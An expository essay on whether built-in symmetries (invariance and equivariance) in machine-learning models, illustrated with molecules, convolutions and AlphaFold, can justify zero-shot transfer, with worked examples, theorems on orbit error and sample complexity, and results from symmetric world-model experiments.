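# Built-in symmetry as a justification for zero-shot transfer: invariance, equivariance and the case of AlphaFold

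## The proposal and the concepts it uses

A machine-learning model has a built-in symmetry when its design, rather than its training, fixes how the output responds to a certain change of the input. Chemists, for example, use models that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, and they can design these models to return exactly the same energy however the molecule is rotated. This property holds before training starts, and training cannot remove it. Some researchers suggest that built-in symmetries could justify using a model on inputs or tasks that its training never covered. Their usual example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

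The hope responds to a problem with foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and people then apply to many different tasks. Much of this use is zero-shot transfer, which means using a trained model on a new kind of input or task with no further training on it. According to Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, the goal was originally a classifier that could handle unseen classes. It expanded to unseen tasks in 2021, when OpenAI's CLIP models raised zero-shot accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%. CLIP learns from images paired with captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "photo of a cat" and "photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so the user doesn't need to supply labelled examples.

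### A request for guarantees

Such methods often work, but it is less clear why anyone should expect them to work on the next task. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) ask for a reason in *Aligning generalization between humans and machines*, a perspective article in the September 2025 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence* that grew out of a workshop of AI researchers and cognitive scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The article distinguishes generalisation as a process (extracting a pattern from examples), as a product (the resulting rule, concept or model) and as an operator (applying the product to new data). People who rely on zero-shot use assume that training has implicitly carried out the process and yielded products that work on entirely new tasks. In the preprint, which first appeared in 2024, Ilievski and colleagues call this assumption "unsubstantiated" and blame it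 for inflated views of how well foundation models generalise.

Ilievski and colleagues' complaint is partly about theory. Classical learning theory covers the case where a model is used on data from the same distribution as its training data. It covers little under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the training inputs, and Ilievski and colleagues find no guarantees for the general case. Benchmark scores only partly make up for this, because a supposedly new test may have leaked into the training data. They cite a study by Li and Flanigan in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks that predated its release and much worse on later ones.

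The article first calls for new ways of generalising that supply "guarantees or reasons to believe" that zero-shot use on new tasks is viable. These are quite different standards, and the article does not choose between them. It suggests two possible ways to meet them. One is to encode invariances and equivariances, as in the image networks that Cohen and Welling described in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016). The article gives AlphaFold as an example of a complex system that uses them. The suggestion takes up one clause, hedged with "potentially", and the article offers no argument connecting AlphaFold's symmetries to its success on anything new.

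The other route uses prototypes. A prototype is a typical member that stands for a whole category, and a new item goes into the category whose prototype it most resembles. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. As evidence for it, Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which a model has to label the parts of traffic images from settings unlike those in its training. Prototypes depend on a good measure of resemblance. If the model represents a new scene badly, the nearest prototype may be the wrong one, so this route seems to offer reasons to believe that transfer will work more than guarantees that it will.

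Neither route removes the need for the second thing Ilievski and colleagues ask for, a theory of when few-shot and zero-shot use is feasible at all. They expect it to combine learning theory with invariances or with analogies between domains. In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) also finds existing theory insufficient to determine whether a model with unlimited data, unlimited computing power and perfect training could be used for everything. Mehta and Harchaoui offer a partial theory for models of CLIP's type. They split the zero-shot error into parts due to badly chosen prompts, predicting labels by way of captions, and finite data. Symmetry plays no role in that split, which suggests that symmetry is at most one ingredient of the theory Ilievski and colleagues have in mind.

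Built-in symmetry is a form of inductive bias. Infinitely many functions fit any finite training set but differ on other inputs, and a method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these functions to others. Some such bias is unavoidable. By the no-free-lunch theorem, which Ilievski and colleagues cite, all learning methods perform equally well on average over every possible distribution when there is no prior knowledge. Built-in symmetry is an unusually strict bias because it excludes every function that breaks the symmetry. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Geometric GNNs for 3D Atomic Systems*, Duval, Mathis and colleagues (2023) credit this restriction with improving generalisation and reducing the amount of data needed.

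### Groups, actions and orbits

A water molecule can illustrate all the terms. If its oxygen atom is at the origin, its two hydrogens can be at (0.76, 0.59, 0) and (−0.76, 0.59, 0), in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A quarter turn in the plane moves the hydrogens to (−0.59, 0.76, 0) and (−0.59, −0.76, 0). A computer now receives different numbers, but the molecule and its energy are the same. Each hydrogen is still 0.96 ångströms from the oxygen, and the hydrogens are still 1.52 ångströms apart.

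The quarter turn belongs to a symmetry group, a set of transformations that meets four conditions. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long introduction to the field, gives them formally. Performing one transformation in the set after another must yield a member of the set; doing nothing must count as a member; every member must have an inverse that undoes it; and in a chain of three, it must not matter which neighbouring pair one combines first. Rotations meet all four conditions. The order of the transformations may still matter. For example, tipping a book forwards and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position from turning it first and then tipping it.

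A group action is a rule for how each member of a group transforms a particular kind of data. The same rotation moves a list of atomic positions, turns a force vector, and leaves a number such as an energy unchanged. Acting with h and then with g must give the same result as acting with the combined transformation gh. If the action is linear, a matrix ρ(g) can represent each g, and this requirement becomes ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). The orbit of an input x is the set of all gx, where g is any member of the group. Under rotation, the orbit of a water molecule is that molecule in every possible orientation.

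A table in *Machine-Learned Potentials for Solvation Modeling* (2025) lists four groups of movements in space that recur in work on molecules, along with permutations, which renumber the atoms without moving them.

| Group | Transformations | Energy of the water molecule | Forces on its atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO(3) | rotations | same | turn with the molecule |
| O(3) | rotations and reflections | same | turn and reflect with the molecule |
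| SE(3) | rotations and translations | same | turn under rotation, stay the same under translation |
| E(3) | rotations, translations and reflections | same | turn and reflect, stay the same under translation |
| Permutations | renumberings of the atoms | same | same forces, listed in the new order |

Translation does not change forces, because a force is a direction and a strength, and neither depends on where the origin lies. The energy column applies to molecules with no external field acting on them, the case for which *Machine learning for molecular simulation* (2019) states the rule.

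Whether a network's symmetry group should include reflections depends on the quantity to predict as well as on the object. *Learning Local Equivariant Representations for Large-Scale Atomistic Dynamics* (2022) counts inversion, which sends every point to the opposite side of the origin, among the symmetries of atomic physics, so a molecule and its mirror image have equal energy. But many molecules are chiral, meaning that they cannot be turned to coincide with their mirror image, just as a left hand cannot be turned to match a right hand. The two forms can act differently as drugs because the proteins they bind to are also chiral. *Structure-based drug design with geometric deep learning* (2022) therefore recommends SE(3), which leaves out reflections, when a network has to give different outputs for the two forms.

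### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input leaves the output as it was:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

It is equivariant if the output transforms in step with the input:

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) for every g and every x.

Here ρ(g) is the action of g on outputs, which may differ from its action on inputs. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing. For a rotation matrix R and atomic positions r, *Sobek* (2026), a paper on equivariant convolutions, writes the molecular example as

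E(Rr) = E(r) and F(Rr) = R F(r),

with E for the energy and F for the forces. If the force on the first hydrogen pulls it straight towards the oxygen, along (−0.79, −0.61, 0), then after the quarter turn it pulls along (0.61, −0.79, 0). That is again straight towards the oxygen, from the hydrogen's new place.

A simple way for a model to satisfy the first equation is to compute the energy only from the distances between atoms. Rotation doesn't change these distances, as *NewtonNet* (2021) shows for its own network. The squared distance between rotated atoms i and j is ‖R(r_j − r_i)‖² = (r_j − r_i)ᵀRᵀR(r_j − r_i), and since RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation, this equals ‖r_j − r_i‖². Anything a network computes from only these distances is also invariant, however complicated the network.

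The second equation then follows because a force is the negative gradient of the energy, F(r) = −∇E(r). Differentiating both sides of E(Rr) = E(r) with respect to the positions gives Rᵀ∇E(Rr) = ∇E(r) by the chain rule. Multiplying by R and changing the sign gives F(Rr) = R F(r). A model with an invariant energy therefore has equivariant forces, provided that it obtains them by differentiating the energy. *Scalar-pathway fidelity improves physical accuracy in short-range equivariant interatomic potentials* (2026) uses this argument to prove that its model's forces rotate correctly.

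A model can satisfy both equations and still be inaccurate. If it assigns every molecule an energy of zero, its energy function is invariant and its forces, which are all zero, are equivariant.

Cohen and Welling give a reason not to make everything inside a network invariant. From invariant features alone, a network cannot determine whether the features are in the right spatial arrangement. For example, a face detector whose internal signals indicated only that two eyes, a nose and a mouth were present would accept a face with its parts shuffled. Equivariant layers keep track of position and orientation, and a last layer can discard this information if the task requires it.

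### The convolution as a worked case

The best-known equivariant operation is the convolution in ordinary image networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image, and at each position records the weighted sum of the pixels underneath. For an image f and a filter ψ, the output at position x is

[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x).

Shifting the image by t changes the pixel value at y to f(y − t) and the output at x to Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x). Because the sum runs over all positions, we can replace y by y + t, which gives Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)), the original output at x − t. The shift has therefore moved the output by t and changed nothing else, which is called translation equivariance. The derivation is Cohen and Welling's, without the sum over colour channels.

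Suppose, for example, that a filter subtracts each pixel in a row from its right-hand neighbour. The row 0, 0, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 then gives 0, 5, −3, −2, 0, 0. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 2, 0, 0 and the output also moves one place, to 0, 0, 5, −3, −2, 0. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of an image can detect it in the others.

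If the pattern moves three places from where it began, however, the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, −3, and the −2 is lost past the edge. The proof needed a sum over all positions, but real images have borders, which is why *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) calls conventional convolutional networks only approximately translation-equivariant. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) also names max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, as a layer that is not equivariant. The problem is the downsampling that usually accompanies it. If a layer keeps one value for every two pixels, a one-pixel shift can change which values it keeps. The guarantee applies to the complete network, so one unsuitable layer can void it.

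Translation equivariance does not imply equivariance to other symmetries. Rotating an image and then applying a fixed filter generally gives a different result from applying the filter first and then rotating. Cohen and Welling's networks extend equivariance to 90-degree rotations and reflections.

Whether the final output should be equivariant or invariant depends on the task. In segmentation, the network labels every pixel, so the labels should shift with the image. In classification, an image of a cat should get the same label wherever the cat appears. *Geometric Deep Learning* describes the usual design for classification, which applies equivariant convolutional layers and then pools over the whole image to discard position.

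### Predicting the structure of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Cells use twenty standard kinds, and biologists write the chain as a string of letters called its sequence. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, and much of the protein's function depends on that structure. Finding a structure by experiment takes months to years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of sequences were known. Experimenters deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures (*Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*) and reached 250,441 entries in March 2026 (wwPDB, *2026 News*, 2026). This archive is the main source of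 training examples for structure predictors.

A structure predictor takes in a protein's sequence and outputs its structure. AlphaFold 2 also takes a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of related proteins from other organisms, lined up so that matching positions share a column. The alignment helps because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so their columns vary together. The output is a set of coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score, called pLDDT, for each amino acid in the chain. Every two years, a community experiment called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of the chain with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.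 Rotation acts on the coordinates that the network builds and returns, but not on the sequence or the alignment, which consist of letters and have no orientation.

### Three kinds of novelty

An input or a task can be "new" to a model in three senses, and a symmetry matters differently for each. Suppose a chemist has trained a model on a collection of small molecules, including water, to predict their energies.

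The least novel kind of new input is a transformed copy of a training input, such as the same water molecule in an orientation that never occurred in the training data. If the training input is x and the transformation is g, the new input is gx. Both inputs lie in the same orbit, so by the invariance equation the model makes the same prediction for both.

A new input of a known kind differs from every training example by more than a rotation, translation or reflection. Ethanol might be missing from the collection, or the chemist might stretch one bond of the water molecule to a length that no training example had. The chemist still wants the energy, but rotations, translations and reflections all preserve distances, so none of them turns a training example into the new molecule. Likewise, none of them turns a protein in AlphaFold's training set into a newly sequenced one.

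In a new task, the correct answers come from a different function, one for which the model has had no training examples. For example, the chemist might use the energy model to predict whether ethanol is toxic, or a biologist might use a structure predictor to judge whether a mutation causes disease.

Whether something is a transformed copy or a new input depends on the choice of group. The mirror image of a chiral molecule is a transformed copy under E(3) but a new input under SE(3). A new input can also be hard to distinguish from a new task, especially in language models, where the user states the task in the input. CLIP is similar, since changing the phrases changes the task.

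Ilievski and colleagues ask for guarantees about new tasks. The equation f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) has the same f on both sides and compares an input only with transformed copies of itself. Deriving such a guarantee from the equation requires further premises about how the new task or input relates to the old.

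## What an exact symmetry guarantees about unseen inputs

When the new input is a transformed copy of an old one, the further premises are few and the guarantee follows in two steps. Let f be the model and f* the true function, which gives the right answer for every input. Let the loss L(a, b) measure how far a prediction a lies from the truth b. Suppose that for every transformation g in the group, every input x and all outputs a and b,

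f*(gx) = ρ(g)f*(x),

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

L(ρ(g)a, ρ(g)b) = L(a, b).

The loss on the transformed input is then

L(f(gx), f*(gx)) = L(ρ(g)f(x), ρ(g)f*(x)) = L(f(x), f*(x)).

The first equality follows from substituting the two equivariance equations, and the second from the property of the loss. The model's error on gx therefore equals its error on x, for every g. This result compares single inputs rather than averages, so it holds however often gx occurs in the training data, even if it never does.

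The theorem guarantees that a model's error is the same for every input on an orbit, but that error may be large. The zero-energy model from the previous section, for example, is equally wrong about a molecule in every orientation. To conclude that a prediction for a new input is good, a user needs a fourth condition, that the new input lies on the orbit of an input the model already handles well.

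### What goes wrong without each condition

The water molecule shows what each condition contributes. Leaving out the third coordinate, the force on its first hydrogen is (−0.79, −0.61), as before, and becomes (0.61, −0.79) after a quarter turn. A model that predicts (−0.69, −0.61) before the turn is off by 0.10. If the model is equivariant, it predicts (0.61, −0.69) after the turn and is again off by 0.10.

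If an electric field adds (0, −0.30) to the force in every orientation of the molecule, the true function is no longer equivariant under rotations of the molecule alone. The true force is now (−0.79, −0.91) before the turn and (0.61, −1.09) after it. If the model predicts (−0.69, −0.91) before the turn, its error there is still 0.10, but equivariance requires it to predict (0.91, −0.69) afterwards, which is off by (0.30, 0.40), or 0.50 in length. More training would not help, because an equivariant model that fits the first orientation perfectly must get the second one wrong.

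If the true function is symmetric but the model is only approximately so, its equivariance error limits the damage. This is the gap between f(gx) and ρ(g)f(x). When the loss is an ordinary distance that ρ(g) preserves, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(gx) − f*(gx)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖.

Suppose the model predicts (0.61, −0.49) for the turned molecule instead of (0.61, −0.69). Its equivariance error is then 0.20 and its prediction error is 0.30, the maximum under the inequality. The bound is useful only if someone knows the equivariance error at the new input, and that error can be large in an ordinary network.

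Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, compared exact and approximate symmetry in networks that forecast convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. One network was exactly equivariant to uniform motion, which adds the same velocity everywhere in the fluid. Its forecast error was 0.71, in the paper's units, both on the original test flows and on flows with an added velocity. An ordinary network's error on the flows with an added velocity was 2.94. Another network was only approximately equivariant to rotation, and its error rose from 0.65 on the original flows to 0.76 on rotated ones. That rise is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it may be noise, but approximate equivariance does not guarantee that the error will stay the same.

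The guarantee also requires a loss that stays the same when ρ(g) acts on both the prediction and the truth. The model's error on the unturned molecule is the vector (0.10, 0). An eighth of a turn changes it to about (0.07, 0.07), which has the same length. But some programs use the sum of the absolute errors along each axis as the loss, and this rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Scaling causes a bigger problem. If the model's output and the truth both double when the input doubles, the distance between them also doubles, so the usual squared error quadruples. For an invariant output such as an energy, ρ(g) does nothing, so any loss works.

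Rotating a water molecule cannot stretch one of its bonds from 0.96 to 1.20 ångströms. Suppose two models predict a force pointing towards the oxygen, one with a strength of 1 at every distance and the other with a strength of d/0.96 at distance d. Both are exactly equivariant, and they agree on the original bond in every orientation. At 1.20 ångströms, however, they predict strengths of 1.00 and 1.25. The symmetry cannot determine which prediction is closer to the truth, so the user needs data or physics to decide.

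### Chains of layers and chains of predictions

If each layer of a network is equivariant, so is the whole network, because a transformation passes through one layer after another:

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(ρ₁(g)f₁(x)) = ρ₂(g)f₂(f₁(x)).

The group must act on the first layer's output in the same way as it acts on the second layer's input. Wang and colleagues point out that the group must therefore act on the hidden layers too, and that both the linear maps and the activation functions between them must be equivariant.

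The same argument applies to forecasts over several steps. Let Φ be a model that predicts the next state of a system, with Φ(gs) = gΦ(s). Feeding its output back in gives Φ(Φ(gs)) = Φ(gΦ(s)) = gΦ(Φ(s)), and so on for any number of steps. Errors still accumulate as the forecast gets longer, but identically for the original and the transformed starting state. If the model also takes an action as input, such as a push in some direction, the action has to rotate with the state.

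A model that is equivariant to g₁ and to g₂ at every input is also equivariant to their combination, since f(g₁g₂x) = ρ(g₁)f(g₂x) = ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂)f(x). Equivariance to a few basic transformations can therefore guarantee equivariance to a large group. In a small example from *Certified World Models* (2026), an action can flip the signs of any combination of a state's six parts, giving 2⁶ = 64 possible actions. The paper's model trains on only seven of these, the six single flips and the action that flips nothing, and is then exact on all 64 up to rounding. After the same training, an ordinary network's error rises from about 0.00002 on the seven actions to 0.59 when all six signs flip. Besides sign symmetry, the model's design makes each part of the next state depend only on the same part of the current state and whether it is flipped, and the seven training actions cover both cases for every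 part.

### Training on a quarter of the orientations

The most direct test of the theorem comes from a different Wang, a mathematician at Stony Brook University. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) studies world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model had an encoder, which turned the scene into a list of numbers called a latent, and a predictor, which took the latent and the action and output the next latent. The 2D scenes came from PushT, a simulator in which a pusher moves a block. The 3D scenes were clouds of points moving under rules that Wang designed to be rotation-symmetric.

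Wang trained the models on scenes within a 90-degree wedge of orientations, then tested them on held-out scenes rotated out of the wedge. The score was the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the actual change, so a model that always predicts no change scores 1. Wang divided the score in the worst unseen group of orientations by the score in the wedge. For the equivariant model, this ratio was 1.00 in every run. For an ordinary network with several times as many parameters, the median ratio over five runs was 12.7 in 2D and 17.2 in 3D.

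The 3D comparison is more informative. In the 2D run that Wang tabulates, the ordinary network scored 1.14 even inside the wedge, so it had learned nothing useful to transfer. In 3D it scored 0.31 inside the wedge and 5.28 in the worst orientation outside it. A further test on PushT, with models that predicted positions and directions instead of latents, showed which predictions failed. In unseen orientations, the ordinary network could still predict the pusher's own movement, which is nearly linear, but its score for the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, much worse than predicting no change.

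Wang repeated the comparison on 1,240 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The arm nearly always pointed downwards in the recordings, so most rotated versions were new to the models. Both models fitted the original movements about equally well, with scores of 0.003 and 0.004. On random rotations, the ordinary network's average error was 11.4 times as large as on the originals, while the equivariant model's error was unchanged. The rotated movements were calculated from the recordings, so this still tests the models on transformed copies rather than on a robot doing something new.

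#### What a ratio of 1.00 can and cannot show

Since the theorem forces the ratio to be 1, measuring 1.00 mainly checks that the code implements the equations. A bug in the encoder or predictor would have changed the ratio, but an equivariant network with random weights would also have scored 1.00. Wang makes this point too, and warns against counting the paper's many ratios of 1.00 as separate pieces of evidence. The ordinary network's failure was less certain in advance. Training could not break the symmetry because Wang used layers that are equivariant whatever their weights, and the measured equivariance error stayed at the level of numerical rounding.

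With 512 training examples in 3D, the equivariant model had an error of 0.43 in every orientation, which is better than predicting no change but far from accurate. The ordinary network had an error of 0.22 inside the wedge and 3.15 across all rotations, so it would have been the better choice for someone who only needed the wedge. Wang's point is that a model with equal error across orientations is as accurate in new orientations as in familiar ones, but may not be accurate in either.

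More data from the wedge did not reliably improve the ordinary network's performance on other orientations. When Wang trained it fully, its score across all rotations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples, then climbed back to 0.96 with 8,192. Training on rotated copies, known as data augmentation, worked much better. In a separate experiment with simpler models, copies covering all rotations cut the ordinary network's ratio from 67 to 1.06 in 2D and from 951 to 1.46 in 3D. Augmentation recovered most of the practical benefit of built-in symmetry, but it also required knowing in advance that the task was symmetric. The network's equivariance error was still several hundred thousand times that of the exact model.

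Wang's simulations also favoured the equivariant model because their rules mostly consisted of operations that the model could represent. This advantage does not show up in the ratios. When Wang added a twisting force between objects, which the equivariant layers could not express, the equivariant model scored 0.30 in the training orientations and the ordinary network scored 0.07. The equivariant model's ratio was still 1.00, and the ordinary network's was 11.7. The layers that implement a correct symmetry can therefore still be too restrictive for the task.

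In another experiment, Wang broke the symmetry of the simulated world by adding a term that acted along one fixed axis. Rotating a test example and its answer together no longer gave a correct pair, so Wang had to simulate new test scenes. The equivariant model's score across all rotations rose from 0.44 to 0.84 at the strongest setting, because the model could not represent the new term, however much data it received.

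#### From predictions to control

Wang also had a planner use the models to choose actions, carry them out in the simulator, observe the result and choose again. The theorem extends to this loop if the planner is also equivariant. When the starting state is rotated, the planner chooses the rotated action, and because the world is symmetric, the next state is rotated too. The same argument then applies to each later step.

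Wang ran each of 48 PushT tasks in its original orientation and in rotated ones, with the same random choices. With the equivariant model and an equivariant planner, the final error in the block's angle was the same across orientations. With the ordinary network and the same planner, the error grew by an average of 3.7 degrees outside the training wedge (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.0).

A symmetry guarantee for one component does not automatically cover a system that contains it. Wang's original planner confined each action to a square, and rotating a square by anything other than a multiple of a quarter turn moves its corners outside the original square. With this planner, results for single tasks changed by up to 34 degrees between orientations, even though the model's symmetry was exact. The changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled on average.

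In 3D, augmentation again closed most but not all of the gap. Over 288 tasks, the ratio of the angle error in unseen orientations to the error in seen ones was 1.40 for the ordinary network, 1.07 for the same network with augmentation and 1.00 for the equivariant model. The interval for the augmented network was 1.01 to 1.12, so its remaining disadvantage may be very small. Wang does not claim that the equivariant model completed more tasks. Neither kind of model often reached both the right position and the right angle. All the experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

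#### Leaving the orbit

In one of Wang's experiments, models trained on scenes with three interacting objects then predicted scenes with two, four, five or six, which no rotation of the training scenes could produce. Errors hardly changed, with a ratio of 1.09 for the equivariant model and 1.05 for an ordinary network with the same object-by-object structure. Rotational symmetry therefore cannot explain the transfer. Wang attributes it to giving each object the average of the signals from the others, because an average, unlike a sum, does not grow with the number of objects. The equivariant model did better only when the scenes were also rotated.

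The equivariant model's error was about two and a half times as large with a single object, which receives no signals, as with three. The word "zero-shot" usually suggests this kind of transfer, which here depended on a design feature that the orbit-error theorem does not cover.

### How much data a symmetry saves

Wang's ordinary network fitted the wedge at least as well as the equivariant one, which seems to contradict the common belief that symmetry improves learning. Statistical theorems support that belief, but they concern average error over a distribution of inputs and compare a method with a symmetric version of itself.

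Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any model f into a symmetric part f̄ and a remainder f⊥ = f − f̄. For an invariant task, f̄(x) is the average of f over the orbit of x. Suppose, for instance, that the correct answer does not depend on the sign of x. The model f(x) = x² + 0.2x then has the symmetric part x² and the remainder 0.2x. For a random input X and a noisy correct answer Y, they prove that

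E‖Y − f(X)‖² − E‖Y − f̄(X)‖² = E‖f⊥(X)‖².

The left side is how much averaging reduces the expected squared error, and the right side is positive unless f was already symmetric. In the example, the reduction is 0.04 if X² averages 1. Elesedy and Zaidi call the benefit strict because earlier work had mostly tightened upper bounds on the error, which can be done even if the error itself doesn't fall.

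The proof requires that the true function be symmetric and that every version of an input be equally likely. If the second requirement fails, averaging can make an accurate model worse. Suppose the truth is x², all the inputs are positive, and a model returns x² for positive x and 0 for negative x. The model makes no errors on these inputs, but averaging its outputs for x and −x would halve its predictions. Wang's wedge breaks the same requirement, since the training data contained only some orientations. Wang's two networks also differed in more than their symmetry.

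For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the benefit exactly. Let there be d independent, normally distributed input variables with equal variance, n training examples and noise of variance σ². If n > d + 1, imposing the correct invariance on the least-squares fit reduces its expected error by

σ² dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here dim A is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the d-dimensional space of linear models. With d = 10, n = 31 and σ² = 1, the denominator is 20, and ordinary least squares has an expected error of 10/20 = 0.50 on top of the noise. If the order of the ten variables is irrelevant, an invariant linear model can depend only on their sum. That leaves one dimension, so dim A is 9 and the symmetry reduces this error by 9/20 = 0.45. If the only symmetry is a change of sign in the first variable, dim A is 1 and the reduction is 0.05. With 211 examples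 instead of 31, both reductions are ten times smaller.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, treat a much broader class of functions. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. They show that, with an invariant kernel, the expected error beyond the noise is at most proportional to

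(σ² vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

M is the space of inputs, and M/G is the space of orbits, in which all versions of an input count as one point. Its volume is vol(M/G), d is now its dimension, and s measures how smooth the true function is. They also prove that no other method can beat this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

A finite group divides the volume by the number of its members, |G|, which has the same effect in the formula as multiplying n by |G|. For example, a property of a set of five items doesn't depend on which of the 5! = 120 possible orders they are listed in. When predicting such a property, 100 training examples are therefore as useful as 12,000 would be to a method without the symmetry. That is the gain in the limit of large samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which studies finite groups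 acting on a sphere, finds that the gain approaches |G| only gradually as n grows, so by its estimate a small training set benefits less.

A continuous group such as the rotations has infinitely many members, and its main effect is to lower d. The positions of m atoms take 3m numbers. Translations account for three of these and rotations for another three, leaving 3m − 6. Water therefore needs three numbers instead of nine, for example the two bond lengths and the angle between them. With s = 5, the exponent in the formula rises from 5/9.5 ≈ 0.53 to 5/6.5 ≈ 0.77. Ten times as much data then divides the error bound by about 5.9 instead of 3.4. The theorem requires a bounded space, so Tahmasebi and Jegelka put the points in a box whose opposite faces join up. Such a box is not symmetric under arbitrary rotations, so for real molecules the calculation is a guide rather than a proof.

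Other work relaxes the assumption of exact symmetry, but its results also concern average error. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache, 2023) gives bounds for symmetries that hold only partly in the model or the data. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the average gap between training and test error under data augmentation. It also finds a trade-off between mild transformations, which do little to prevent overfitting, and drastic ones, which distort the data.

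The theorems of Elesedy and Zaidi and of Tahmasebi and Jegelka assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. They can imply that a chemist needs fewer molecules to reach a given average error on the kinds of molecules already sampled, but they do not bound the error on a new kind of input. If the distribution contains no ethanol, the error on ethanol does not count toward the average and could be any size.

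## Choosing a symmetry and checking that it holds

The orbit-error theorem assumes that the true function is symmetric. Inspecting the model can't establish this, so the designer has to choose the group from knowledge of the task. One way is to apply a transformation to typical inputs, then consult an expert or run a simulator to find out how the right answer changes. If it always changes by the same known rule ρ(g), the designer can add the transformation to the group.

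Choosing one symmetry also brings in others, because a group is closed under combination. Someone who wants a digit classifier to ignore small tilts, for example, might make it invariant to 10-degree rotations. Eighteen of these make a half turn, which changes a 6 into a 9, so the classifier would have to give both digits the same label. Tolerance of small tilts is a reasonable goal, but it is not a group symmetry, so training on slightly tilted copies is a better way to get it.

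Proteins are chiral because cells build them almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and a mirrored protein would need right-handed ones. A network that works only from distances gives the same output for a protein and its mirror image, even if its designer wanted invariance only to rotations and translations.

Gravity breaks a symmetry by singling out a direction. Suppose a model predicts where a ball will be one second after its release. The ball falls 4.9 metres. If the model is equivariant to all rotations and its input describes only the ball and the room, then tipping the room on its side forces it to predict a fall of 4.9 metres sideways. The designer can shrink the group to rotations about the vertical, or supply the direction of gravity, v, as an input that rotates with the scene:

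f(Rx, Rv) = R f(x, v).

*Symmetry in the Wild* (Rygiel, Suk and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for fluids. The flow equations are equivariant under E(3) only if any external forces transform with the geometry, and boundary conditions, such as the inflow, must transform with it too.

Including the direction of gravity in the input makes the equation true, but the guarantee still does not cover every tipped scene. Rotating a chair that lies on its side under ordinary gravity until it stands upright also turns gravity sideways, and no training example from Earth has sideways gravity. Among scenes that occur on Earth, the equation still relates only those that differ by a rotation about the vertical axis.

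### What a wrong invariance costs

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Dian Wang, Xupeng Zhu and colleagues (2023) classify each pairing of an input x with a transformation g. If gx also occurs in the data and its true answer is ρ(g)f*(x), the model's equivariance is correct for that pair. If gx occurs but has a different answer, the equivariance is incorrect. If gx never occurs, it is extrinsic. In digit recognition, for example, equivariance to a half turn is correct for a 0, incorrect for a 6 because it becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4 because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

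Zero-shot use on transformed copies starts as a case of extrinsic equivariance, because the copies are missing from the training data. Checking whether the symmetry holds for them therefore requires knowledge of the task or new measurements.

Incorrect equivariance forces a minimum error, as a small example from Wang and colleagues shows. A group acts on four possible inputs by swapping x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, while x₂ and x₃ share a label and account for the remaining 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label. Its best choice is the label of x₁, which is wrong whenever x₀ occurs, so its error rate is at least 30%. For any number of labels, the best choice on each orbit is the most probable label, and the minimum error is the total probability of the inputs with other labels.

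For numerical answers, the minimum depends on how far the true answers spread within an orbit. Let the true answer be 0 for x₀ and 1 for x₁, and let the model return the number c for both. Its contribution to the expected squared error is

0.3c² + 0.4(1 − c)².

The derivative, 0.6c − 0.8(1 − c), is zero at c = 4/7, the average answer on the orbit. The error there is about 0.17, which equals the orbit's probability, 0.7, times the variance of the true answers within it, 12/49. Wang and colleagues prove the general version:

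expected squared error ≥ Σ P(orbit) × Var(true answers on the orbit),

with an integral in place of the sum if there are infinitely many orbits. No amount of training data lowers this bound.

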